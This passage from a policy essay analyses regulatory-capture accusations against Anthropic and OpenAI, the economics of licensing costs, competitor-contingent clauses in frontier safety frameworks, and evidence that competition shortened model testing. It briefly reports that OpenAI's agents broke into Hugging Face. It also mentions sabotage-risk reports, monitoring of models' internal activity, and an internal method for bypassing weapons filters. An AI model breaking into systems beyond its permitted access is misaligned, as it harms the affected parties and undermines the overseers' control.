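| Raise rivals' costs (Salop and Scheffman) | Expensive duties that also cover small companies | Exemptions by size; fees in proportion to revenue |
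| Prove its quality (Leland) | Strict outside tests that it already passes | Lenient evaluators |
| Be careful without falling behind | Duties that bind every close competitor | Gaps that let close competitors escape |

Some requests fit more than one row. For example, a strict test that a leading company already passes may accurately signal quality, keep out newcomers, or both.

### What a fixed cost does to small companies

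Suppose a licence costs every developer, whatever its size, $20 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue for three companies. It also shows the shares if the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, or if the three companies split the total cost in proportion to revenue.

| Annual revenue | Everyone pays $20 million | With the exemption | With shared costs |
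| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| $500 million | 4% | 0%, but 4% with a dollar more | 0.12% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% | 0.12% |

Without an exemption, the burden on the smallest company is a thousand times as heavy as on the largest, but the largest would not necessarily gain from the rule. If it took all of the smallest company's customers, it would have to keep 40 cents of every dollar they spent as profit to cover its own $20 million cost. Getting rid of one rival that size would not be worth the money to a leader unless it was worried about what the rival might become. Otherwise, it would have to be worried about many small rivals.

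Comparing the cost of a licence with a company's revenue can also be misleading. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American companies were doing it. For a new company with $50 million in revenue that spends $1 billion on its first frontier model, the licence adds 2% to its spending. The price of computing power would be a far greater barrier to such a company than the licence.

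The exemption protects small companies but may discourage them from growing past the threshold. A company with a 10% profit margin would need another $200 million in revenue to make up for the $20 million it starts paying when its revenue passes $500 million. This probably matters less for AI companies than for slower-growing businesses, since a company whose revenue triples every year would pass through that range within months.

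The more serious problem, which Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047, is that smaller models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about ones that users can download and customise until few safeguards are left. Exempting these models to spare small companies the fixed cost therefore leaves a gap in safety.

Sharing the cost would solve part of the problem. In the last column of the table, every company faces the same duties, but the smallest pays about $59,000 and the largest about $59 million. Anthropic suggested pooled or government funding for outside evaluators in its June 2026 framework, though its reason was to keep them financially independent of the companies they judge. With pooled funding, a small company would still lose staff time, and a delay may hurt it more than it would hurt a company with other products to sell.

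### The charge against OpenAI and Anthropic

Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* appeared in the week of Altman's Senate testimony. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, argued that compliance costs discourage new companies and concentrate the industry. The group wrote that it was easy for Altman to advocate licences when OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars in support. It also rejected exempting small companies as a solution, arguing that startups would then have no incentive to grow past an arbitrary size.

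The group also feared that officials would refuse licences to chatbots whose politics they disliked. That objection doesn't depend on Altman's motives, and would apply just as much if every AI company opposed licensing.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, first accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He left that job in March 2026 but still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In August he said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval.

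In September, after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and do it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

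That last line appears in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, who says that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of it. The column rightly points out that an audit costs a startup about as much as it costs a large company, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does, so liability is much less useful for keeping out small competitors. But liability is weakest against small companies that build very dangerous models, and a size threshold misses those companies too.

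If Sacks means that Anthropic asked to replace liability with approval, he is wrong. Anthropic's June framework says that complying with a federal law should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour under state liability law.

Sacks's most specific charge concerns the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. On October 17 he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he called the duties in Amodei's latest plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* notes that the leading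 models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the threshold.

If compute were the only criterion, Sacks would have a strong case. A chip from Nvidia's H100 generation performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, training the model would cost about $14 million, which many startups could afford. The $20 million licence in the example would cost them more than the training.

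But Anthropic's June framework also exempts companies below its revenue and spending limits, which would include a startup making custom models for businesses. A bill that kept the compute threshold but dropped those limits would do roughly what Sacks fears.

### A different charge from the left

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Sacks that Anthropic's proposals serve Anthropic's own interests, but wants more government enforcement. Karpf, a scholar of political communication, believes that Amodei means what he says, but notes that he is not worried enough to postpone taking Anthropic public. Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing that it already does, which would give it an advantage over companies that have not started. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder the company.

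Karpf is most concerned about who checks the companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, Karpf argues, evaluators would either earn much less than the engineers around them, leading many to apply for jobs at the company, or earn similar salaries paid by people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

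This is the second kind of capture, in which the rules are too weak on the leading companies. The lenient terms for evaluators in Anthropic's October draft bill are some evidence for it, because a company that only wanted to keep out startups would have had little reason to make evaluation so cheap.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is more suspicious than Karpf and calls the chief executives' warnings a misdirection play. He writes that the executives talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent.

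### How Anthropic answers

Anthropic's main answer is that its proposals exempt small companies. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. Amodei wrote on X in August 2026 that Anthropic had objected to the threshold in California's SB 1047 because it was too low. A company trying to raise small rivals' costs would have favored a low threshold. But the objection is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic was much smaller in 2024 and may have been protecting itself.

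Some safety advocates thought that Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 weakened the bill too much and suited its business, according to *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But a company that hoped to use the bill against startups would have wanted it stricter.

Amodei also answers that the duties would fall hardest on the leading companies. He supports more rigorous tests for frontier models than for models behind the frontier, and his version of pacing would slow the best models without holding back those catching up. Penalties under Anthropic's framework would also rise with a company's global revenue.

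This helps companies that are well behind, but not necessarily the closest competitors. In the same post, Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. By late 2026 the best of these were only a few months behind, so the tests would apply to the rivals most likely to take Anthropic's customers. There is a good safety reason to test open-weight models before release, but Stigler would also expect an industry worried about cheap substitutes to support such tests.

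Amodei also says that pacing would hurt frontier companies' business, including his own company's. That doesn't rule out selfish motives. Salop and Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. A joint slowdown might even raise the leaders' profits, because each spends billions to keep up with the others and could spend less if they all did. Sacks's word "cartel" describes this possibility better than "regulatory capture" does.

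A cartel profits only if outsiders can't take its customers. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down while Moonshot did not, Moonshot would soon have the best model. The leaders therefore need a way to restrain outsiders whether they want safety or profit, so we can't infer their motive from their support for export controls on chips.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, accepts that regulation is often easier for large companies, but denies that this settles the matter. Restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules better than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and their customers are better off with the rules. Safety rules can therefore leave plenty of competition, though opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model.

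### Whether a sincere company would slow down anyway

Sacks is in effect arguing that a company that really feared its own technology would slow down without waiting for a law. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, as in the earlier example of two labs, so a company with sincere fears might keep rushing and ask for a rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere company has a 30% chance of taking a step alone that hurts its business, because competition usually deters it, and an insincere company has a 5% chance. Someone who initially thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not should raise the probability that it is sincere to 86% if it takes the step, but lower it only to 42% if it doesn't. If acting alone did little harm to its business, a sincere company might do it 90% of the time, and inaction would then lower the probability to about 10%. Sacks's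 test works well only in the last case, where caution is hardly a competitive disadvantage.

Sacks could reply that Anthropic and OpenAI can agree with each other to delay their products, but such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for government support. Google, SpaceX and the Chinese companies would also have to join, or Anthropic and OpenAI would still lose ground to them. Sacks is right that each company could take smaller steps on its own without anyone's permission.

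Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for other companies, and in November it delayed training its next model. Amodei presents the November measures as showing belief in his principles for legislation, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

These steps are stronger evidence of sincerity when a company sacrifices more to take them. He writes that responsible practices attract good employees, and sometimes customers and favourable coverage, which pushes other companies to adopt the practices too. If he is right, the steps require less sacrifice than they seem to, and some bring enough benefit to make up for it, so an insincere company could take them too. A delay in training is better evidence than an office for evaluators, because a company can't easily recover lost time in a race.

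Sacks has interests of his own. He made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, and venture capitalists have a lot to lose from rules that burden startups. He may also be sincere. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," and someone who believes that will naturally suspect a selfish motive when a company asks for regulation.

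### What could tell the motives apart

A company's general statements in favour of regulation reveal little about its motives, because it risks almost nothing by making them. It would be more informative if a leading company asked for a test that its own model might fail, or kept supporting a rule that had blocked one of its releases. Support for sharing costs in proportion to revenue would count against the theory that it wants to burden startups. Asking for a lower threshold just as a small rival was catching up, with no new evidence that the rival's models were dangerous, would count strongly for the theory. Private drafts and lobbying records are also better evidence than essays, since companies write essays for the public.

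The evidence so far doesn't suggest that Anthropic mainly wants to keep out startups. Its size thresholds, its objection to the lower threshold in SB 1047 and its support for penalties that rise with revenue are all evidence against this. There is better evidence that it prefers rules it can comfortably live with, as Karpf says. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 also fits poorly with an aim of keeping out startups, since OpenAI did not try to extend the bill to the small developers it exempted.

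Even a rule sought for selfish reasons may be a good one. In the example based on Leland's argument, a seller of quality 90 has a selfish reason to support the minimum of 33⅓, and the law still rescues the market. The motive becomes a problem when the seller also gets to choose the minimum. So it makes sense for legislators to listen to the leading companies about how to test a model, but to be much more careful about letting them decide whose models must be tested and what counts as passing.

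The grounds on which a regulator can refuse a company also matter. The Civil Aeronautics Board could turn away a safe airline because it thought the public didn't need another one, whereas a health inspector can't close a clean kitchen because the street has enough restaurants. Anthropic's framework is closer to health inspection. Under one of its options, the agency could act only on listed violations and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A startup with a safe model could still struggle to pay for the evaluation, but the agency would have no power to reject it to limit competition.

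## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

Without a licensing law, developers mostly set their own limits in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. A strict framework may slow a company down relative to its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by making some of their commitments depend on what competitors do.

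### Three kinds of promise

A company can make a unilateral commitment, which it will keep whatever its rivals do. It can also commit to a high standard but allow itself an exception if a rival is careless. Or it can make a competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only if rivals take comparable measures.

An exception and a contingent commitment amount to the same thing when a company knows how careful its rivals are. When it doesn't know, they have opposite effects:

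| Promise | Rivals are clearly careful | Rivals are clearly careless | Nobody can tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | High standard | High standard | High standard |
| With an exception | High standard | May be lower | High standard |
| Competitor-contingent | High standard | May be lower | May be lower |

Companies often won't be able to tell whether their rivals are careful, because they can't see most of each other's security and internal testing. Suppose rivals are clearly careful 20% of the time, clearly careless 20% of the time, and impossible to judge the other 60%. A company that promises to meet a high standard unless rivals are clearly careless would then have to meet it 80% of the time, while one that promises to meet it only if rivals are clearly careful would have to meet it just 20% of the time.

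### How Anthropic's exception grew

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". Its example, quoted by Williams and Freund, was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it. The exception would not have covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards.

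The second version, of October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards, even if that developer was not malicious and no catastrophe was near. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

From then on, ordinary competition was enough to release Anthropic from its strictest promises. But the exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which many people took at face value.

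Anthropic removed this language, and the implied promise to pause, in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the removal its biggest change. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

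So Anthropic weakened its promise because of competition it expected, not because a careless rival had already forced it to choose. This is good evidence that the perception of a race affects what companies promise, but much weaker evidence that competition had made Anthropic's models less safe by then.

Anthropic could have kept the old exception and used it if needed. Williams and Freund think this would have given it a perverse incentive to argue that it was adding very little risk, even when it wasn't. The old policy already gave Anthropic a similar incentive not to announce that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

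Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that such judgments were getting harder to make with confidence. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold two weeks later.

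A critic could say that Anthropic moved the threshold just before one of its models would have crossed it. But Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it thought the model was below the threshold. Its new policy also requires regular reports on all the company's public models.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Like version 3.0, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

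Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations for the industry on models that can automate AI research. The company plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and publish its findings. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should have a strong argument that even a state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and that even the developer's own chief executive could not cause one by misusing it. Anthropic writes in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following [these recommendations] unilaterally".

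The rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitments about future models but did not lower its existing safeguards. Protecting future models from theft by states, for example, went from a requirement to a recommendation. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them.

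Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments, and it has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it planned to develop an internal method of bypassing its own biological and chemical weapons filters that would work at least as well as those of all the outsiders it pays to try. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic had good reasons to pursue it in a race, since the work makes its products harder to misuse without delaying a release.

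The promises about competitors are in Appendix A, which covers these situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
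| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

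The table leaves out the case that most resembles a race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, or when it can't tell how careful its competitors are. In April it added that it may pause in any circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix doesn't cover. These statements leave the decision entirely to Anthropic, which did delay training its next model in November.

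The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse in private. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

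### When a model counts as highly capable

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year improves models as much as a ninefold increase in scale would, a year at double the pace would improve them as much as an 81-fold increase.

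The revisions have made this threshold harder to reach, or at least ruled out the easier readings of it. In April Anthropic explained that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it, because progress might not double as a result. In July it also ruled out cases where AI speeds up research dramatically but other obstacles grow and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible aim, but a model vital to a company's research could fall below the threshold simply because the company was running out of chips.

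Anthropic may nonetheless be close to the threshold for automated research. Amodei's September remark about AI speeding up its own development sounds much like a description of that threshold. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. If that part was the automated research threshold, the promises to delay could now matter in practice.

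### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous models into two levels. A model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development. If another developer reaches either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

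- It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it, which would be much harder for OpenAI to confirm.

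These conditions are serious, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause quickly drew criticism. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

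Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Under the framework, the safety group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions. If Coggins and colleagues are right, removing the competitor clause would not make the rest a firm promise.

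OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Using it would require a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI's 2026 announcements described stricter precautions instead. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new monitoring, a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time and required stronger safeguards for it.

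OpenAI may soon change or drop the clause. In August it promised to revise the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It has given technical reasons for the revision and did not mention competitors in the announcement.

### What the law can enforce

California's SB 53 penalises developers that breach their published frameworks. OpenAI complies with the law through a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no competitor clause that it could use as a defence. In that document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, whatever other companies are doing. Anthropic also has a separate framework for its legal duties.

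This arrangement limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards by citing a rival. The limit is loose, since OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable and can amend the document. Still, the arrangement suggests that a company can accept an unconditional duty when its main competitors have the same one.

### Similar clauses elsewhere

Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional before either company adopted its latest wording. In its February 2025 framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. Meta's framework from the same month was conditional in a subtler way. Meta put a model in its most dangerous category only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could take Meta's model out of that category.

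### Is an honest weak promise better than a strong one?

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its safety commitments but came to see it more positively. They describe three options Anthropic would have had if it lacked the safeguards it had promised. It could pause, which it believed would end its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception in it. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They think the last option is best, because being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow.

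They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. Pausing would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high and then justifying the release will not have the same effect.

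Critics object that people had understood the old promise as binding. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. They were less troubled than others because the promise had always included the exception and they had never thought a pause was likely. That reaction is reasonable for someone who knew about the exception, but an employee, customer or legislator who relied on the promise has reason to expect less from Anthropic's next one.

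The argument for candour is strongest if the old promise was worthless, and it may not have been. Suppose Anthropic had a 10% chance of pausing in a dangerous situation without a promise and a 30% chance with one. The promise would usually have failed, but it would have tripled the chance of a pause. Someone who accepts these numbers should want Anthropic to have retained the promise and moved the exception from the footnote to the first page. Williams and Freund could reply that each failure makes all such promises less credible, including other companies'.

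They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's reports and roadmap. Many of those companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the fear is plausible. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already made their safeguards partly conditional in early 2025, and OpenAI's main changes since February 2026 have made its framework stricter. Imitation may be a greater danger among companies further from the frontier, which get less scrutiny.

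Another of their criticisms is now somewhat weaker. Karnofsky wrote that sufficient regulation didn't look likely, and Williams and Freund replied that a company blaming a collective action problem should push harder for rules that would solve it. Three months later, Anthropic proposed compulsory testing with some power to block releases. Anthropic had already written in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. This would be a form of licensing if the third parties could also stop a developer whose argument failed.

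In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for the labs to act together to pace AI development, and for government measures that change the labs' incentives and help with monitoring.

### What happens when both companies have a clause

Suppose two companies each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If both have strong safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 1%. If only one has weak safeguards, the chance is 10%, because attackers will use that company's model. If both have weak safeguards, it is 11%.

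When B's safeguards are weak, A can truthfully argue that weakening its own adds only one percentage point of risk. B can truthfully argue the same when A's are weak. Yet the two companies could cut the risk from 11% to 1% if both strengthened their safeguards.

If both frameworks have exceptions, A and B start with strong safeguards, and neither can use its exception until the other lets its safeguards slip or appears to. One of them probably will eventually. If each company has a 10% chance per year of seeming careless, there is a 47% chance that at least one will seem careless within three years. Competition also makes a company more likely to misjudge its rival, because a company that wants to go faster has a motive to believe the worst about the other.

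OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is a good defence against a race to the bottom, because two companies can't follow each other down if each must stay above the other. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 and companies A and B both start at 8. If B falls to 5, A may go down to 6 but not to 5. B can't then use A as an excuse to go lower, because A is still above it.

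The requirement works less well against a third company, C, which has made no promises. If C is at 3, the requirement allows both A and B to go down to 4, and if C drops to 1, they can follow it to 2. The other conditions might stop them, especially the one about overall risk. But a company could judge each step against the risk at the time, and small increases can add up. Five steps that each raise the total risk by 2% raise it by about 10%.

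Contingent promises can fail in the opposite way, because nobody goes first. If A and B both have weak safeguards, and each has promised only to match a careful rival, neither promise takes effect. Anthropic's promise about what it will do when it has a lead could solve this. Suppose A has made that promise and is far ahead, so it must strengthen its safeguards before it continues. If B has promised to match careful rivals and catches up while A's safeguards are still strong, B must strengthen its own. A then has a careful rival, so it must keep its safeguards in place.

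Suppose developer A promises to keep strong safeguards while it is ahead, and developer B promises to match A's safeguards. A's promise lasts only as long as its lead. If A sees B approaching and relaxes first, B has no strong safeguards to match, and both can end up with weak ones. The same two promises can lead to strong or weak safeguards at both developers, depending on who moves first. With rivals only months behind, Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model.

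Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is less likely to apply the more competitors it has. The promise holds only if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, is careful, so a single careless one in any country can release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about all of them. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for each competitor, it would get it for both of two competitors 64% of the time, but for all of five only 33% of the time.

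Anthropic's promise to adopt better safeguards doesn't have this weakness, since a single competitor with better safeguards is enough to trigger it. Suppose company A has better security and company B has better monitoring. If both have made this promise, and the costs are similar, each should try to copy the other's strength, and both end up better protected than either was before.

OpenAI's new monitoring is a possible example. It inspects a model's internal activity at every step and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. If this is significantly better than what Anthropic has, Anthropic should make a serious effort to match it, even if doing so is very burdensome, unless the burden would be greater for Anthropic than for OpenAI. But Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up, so if the safeguard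 takes months to build, Anthropic could release a model that needs it before it is ready.

All these clauses depend on what companies know about each other, so openness can lead companies to weaken their safeguards as well as to keep them. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as risky. OpenAI might cite such an admission as confirmation that a competitor lacks adequate safeguards. If OpenAI then announced that it was lowering its own safeguards, Anthropic would have evidence that not all of its competitors were careful.

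A promise to match a careful rival has no effect if secrecy keeps anyone from identifying one. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Evaluators who work inside several companies could provide some of that information, if the companies let them compare what they find.

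## Evidence that competition changes testing, disclosure and release

Competition has changed what AI companies promise. It is harder to show that it has changed how long they test a model, what they publish about it or when they release it, because a company may test less or publish late for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. Four kinds of evidence would help:

- The company changed its plans just after a rival's release, or just before one it expected.
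- People who know how the company made the decision say that rivals were the reason.
- Companies under more pressure do less than similar companies under less, or one company does less as its rivals get closer.
- Other causes, such as cost, better testing tools or a changed view of the risk, don't fit the facts.

Release timing is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to find and the least useful, because AI companies release models so often. If four rivals each release six models a year at random times, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of those releases will fall in the two weeks before any given date. A rushed release soon after a rival's is therefore weak evidence that competition caused the rush, unless the company also changed its planned release date.

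Evidence is much stronger when it includes a good comparison group. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from climate policy. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, whose emissions show roughly what would have happened without the rule. The effect of competition on AI companies can't be measured this way because there is no comparable group of AI companies without rivals.

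Strong evidence would have to pass at least one of the first three tests and make other causes unlikely. Evidence that passes at least one of those tests but leaves a good alternative explanation is moderate, and all other evidence is weak.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, down from months. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023, according to one person, and found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released that April, had less than a week. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

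This case passes two of the tests. The sources named competition as the cause, and OpenAI had no close rival when it was testing GPT-4 but had several by 2025. Automation is a serious alternative explanation, since a script can do in an hour what once took a person a week. But it explains less well why OpenAI gave less time to outside testers, who use their own methods.

The Washington Post had reported similar time pressure a year earlier at OpenAI, which fitted its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

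In the same month as the o3 reports, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example in elections, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. But a safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. The latest draft of the EU's code of practice had also made tests for disinformation voluntary, and its drafters were not competing to release models. A changed view of the risk explains OpenAI's decision at least as well as competition does.

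OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that "voluntary commitments only go so far." She said companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse, and often released new models before publishing the documents they had promised, or without publishing them at all.

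Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card only in August.

A company in a race may not gain much by publishing its test results late. If it has already done the tests, writing them up takes a few people a few days, and it can release the model in the meantime. Competition could still delay the report indirectly, if the people writing it also have to test the next model. A company might also hold back a report because the results were bad, which it would have some reason to do even without rivals.

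Comparing the companies doesn't clarify the effect of competition much either. OpenAI was ahead, Google was catching up and xAI was a newcomer, yet all three published their model reports late or not at all. Anthropic faced the same rivals but published its report on Claude Opus 4 the day it released the model in May 2025, so competitive pressure alone doesn't determine what a company publishes.

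California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such reports by the day of release. The clearest case from 2026 is about what an outside evaluator could publish.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

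These redactions are the best evidence that competition changes disclosure, because the company said it made them because of rivals, and neither cost nor a changed view of the risk can explain them. But they don't show that competition made anyone less safe. Publishing information that helps other developers would also speed up the race, so a company that cared only about safety might make some of the same redactions. Even so, the public can't judge the redacted evidence for itself, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

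| Case | Timing | Testimony | Comparison | Other causes unlikely | Evidence that competition was the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
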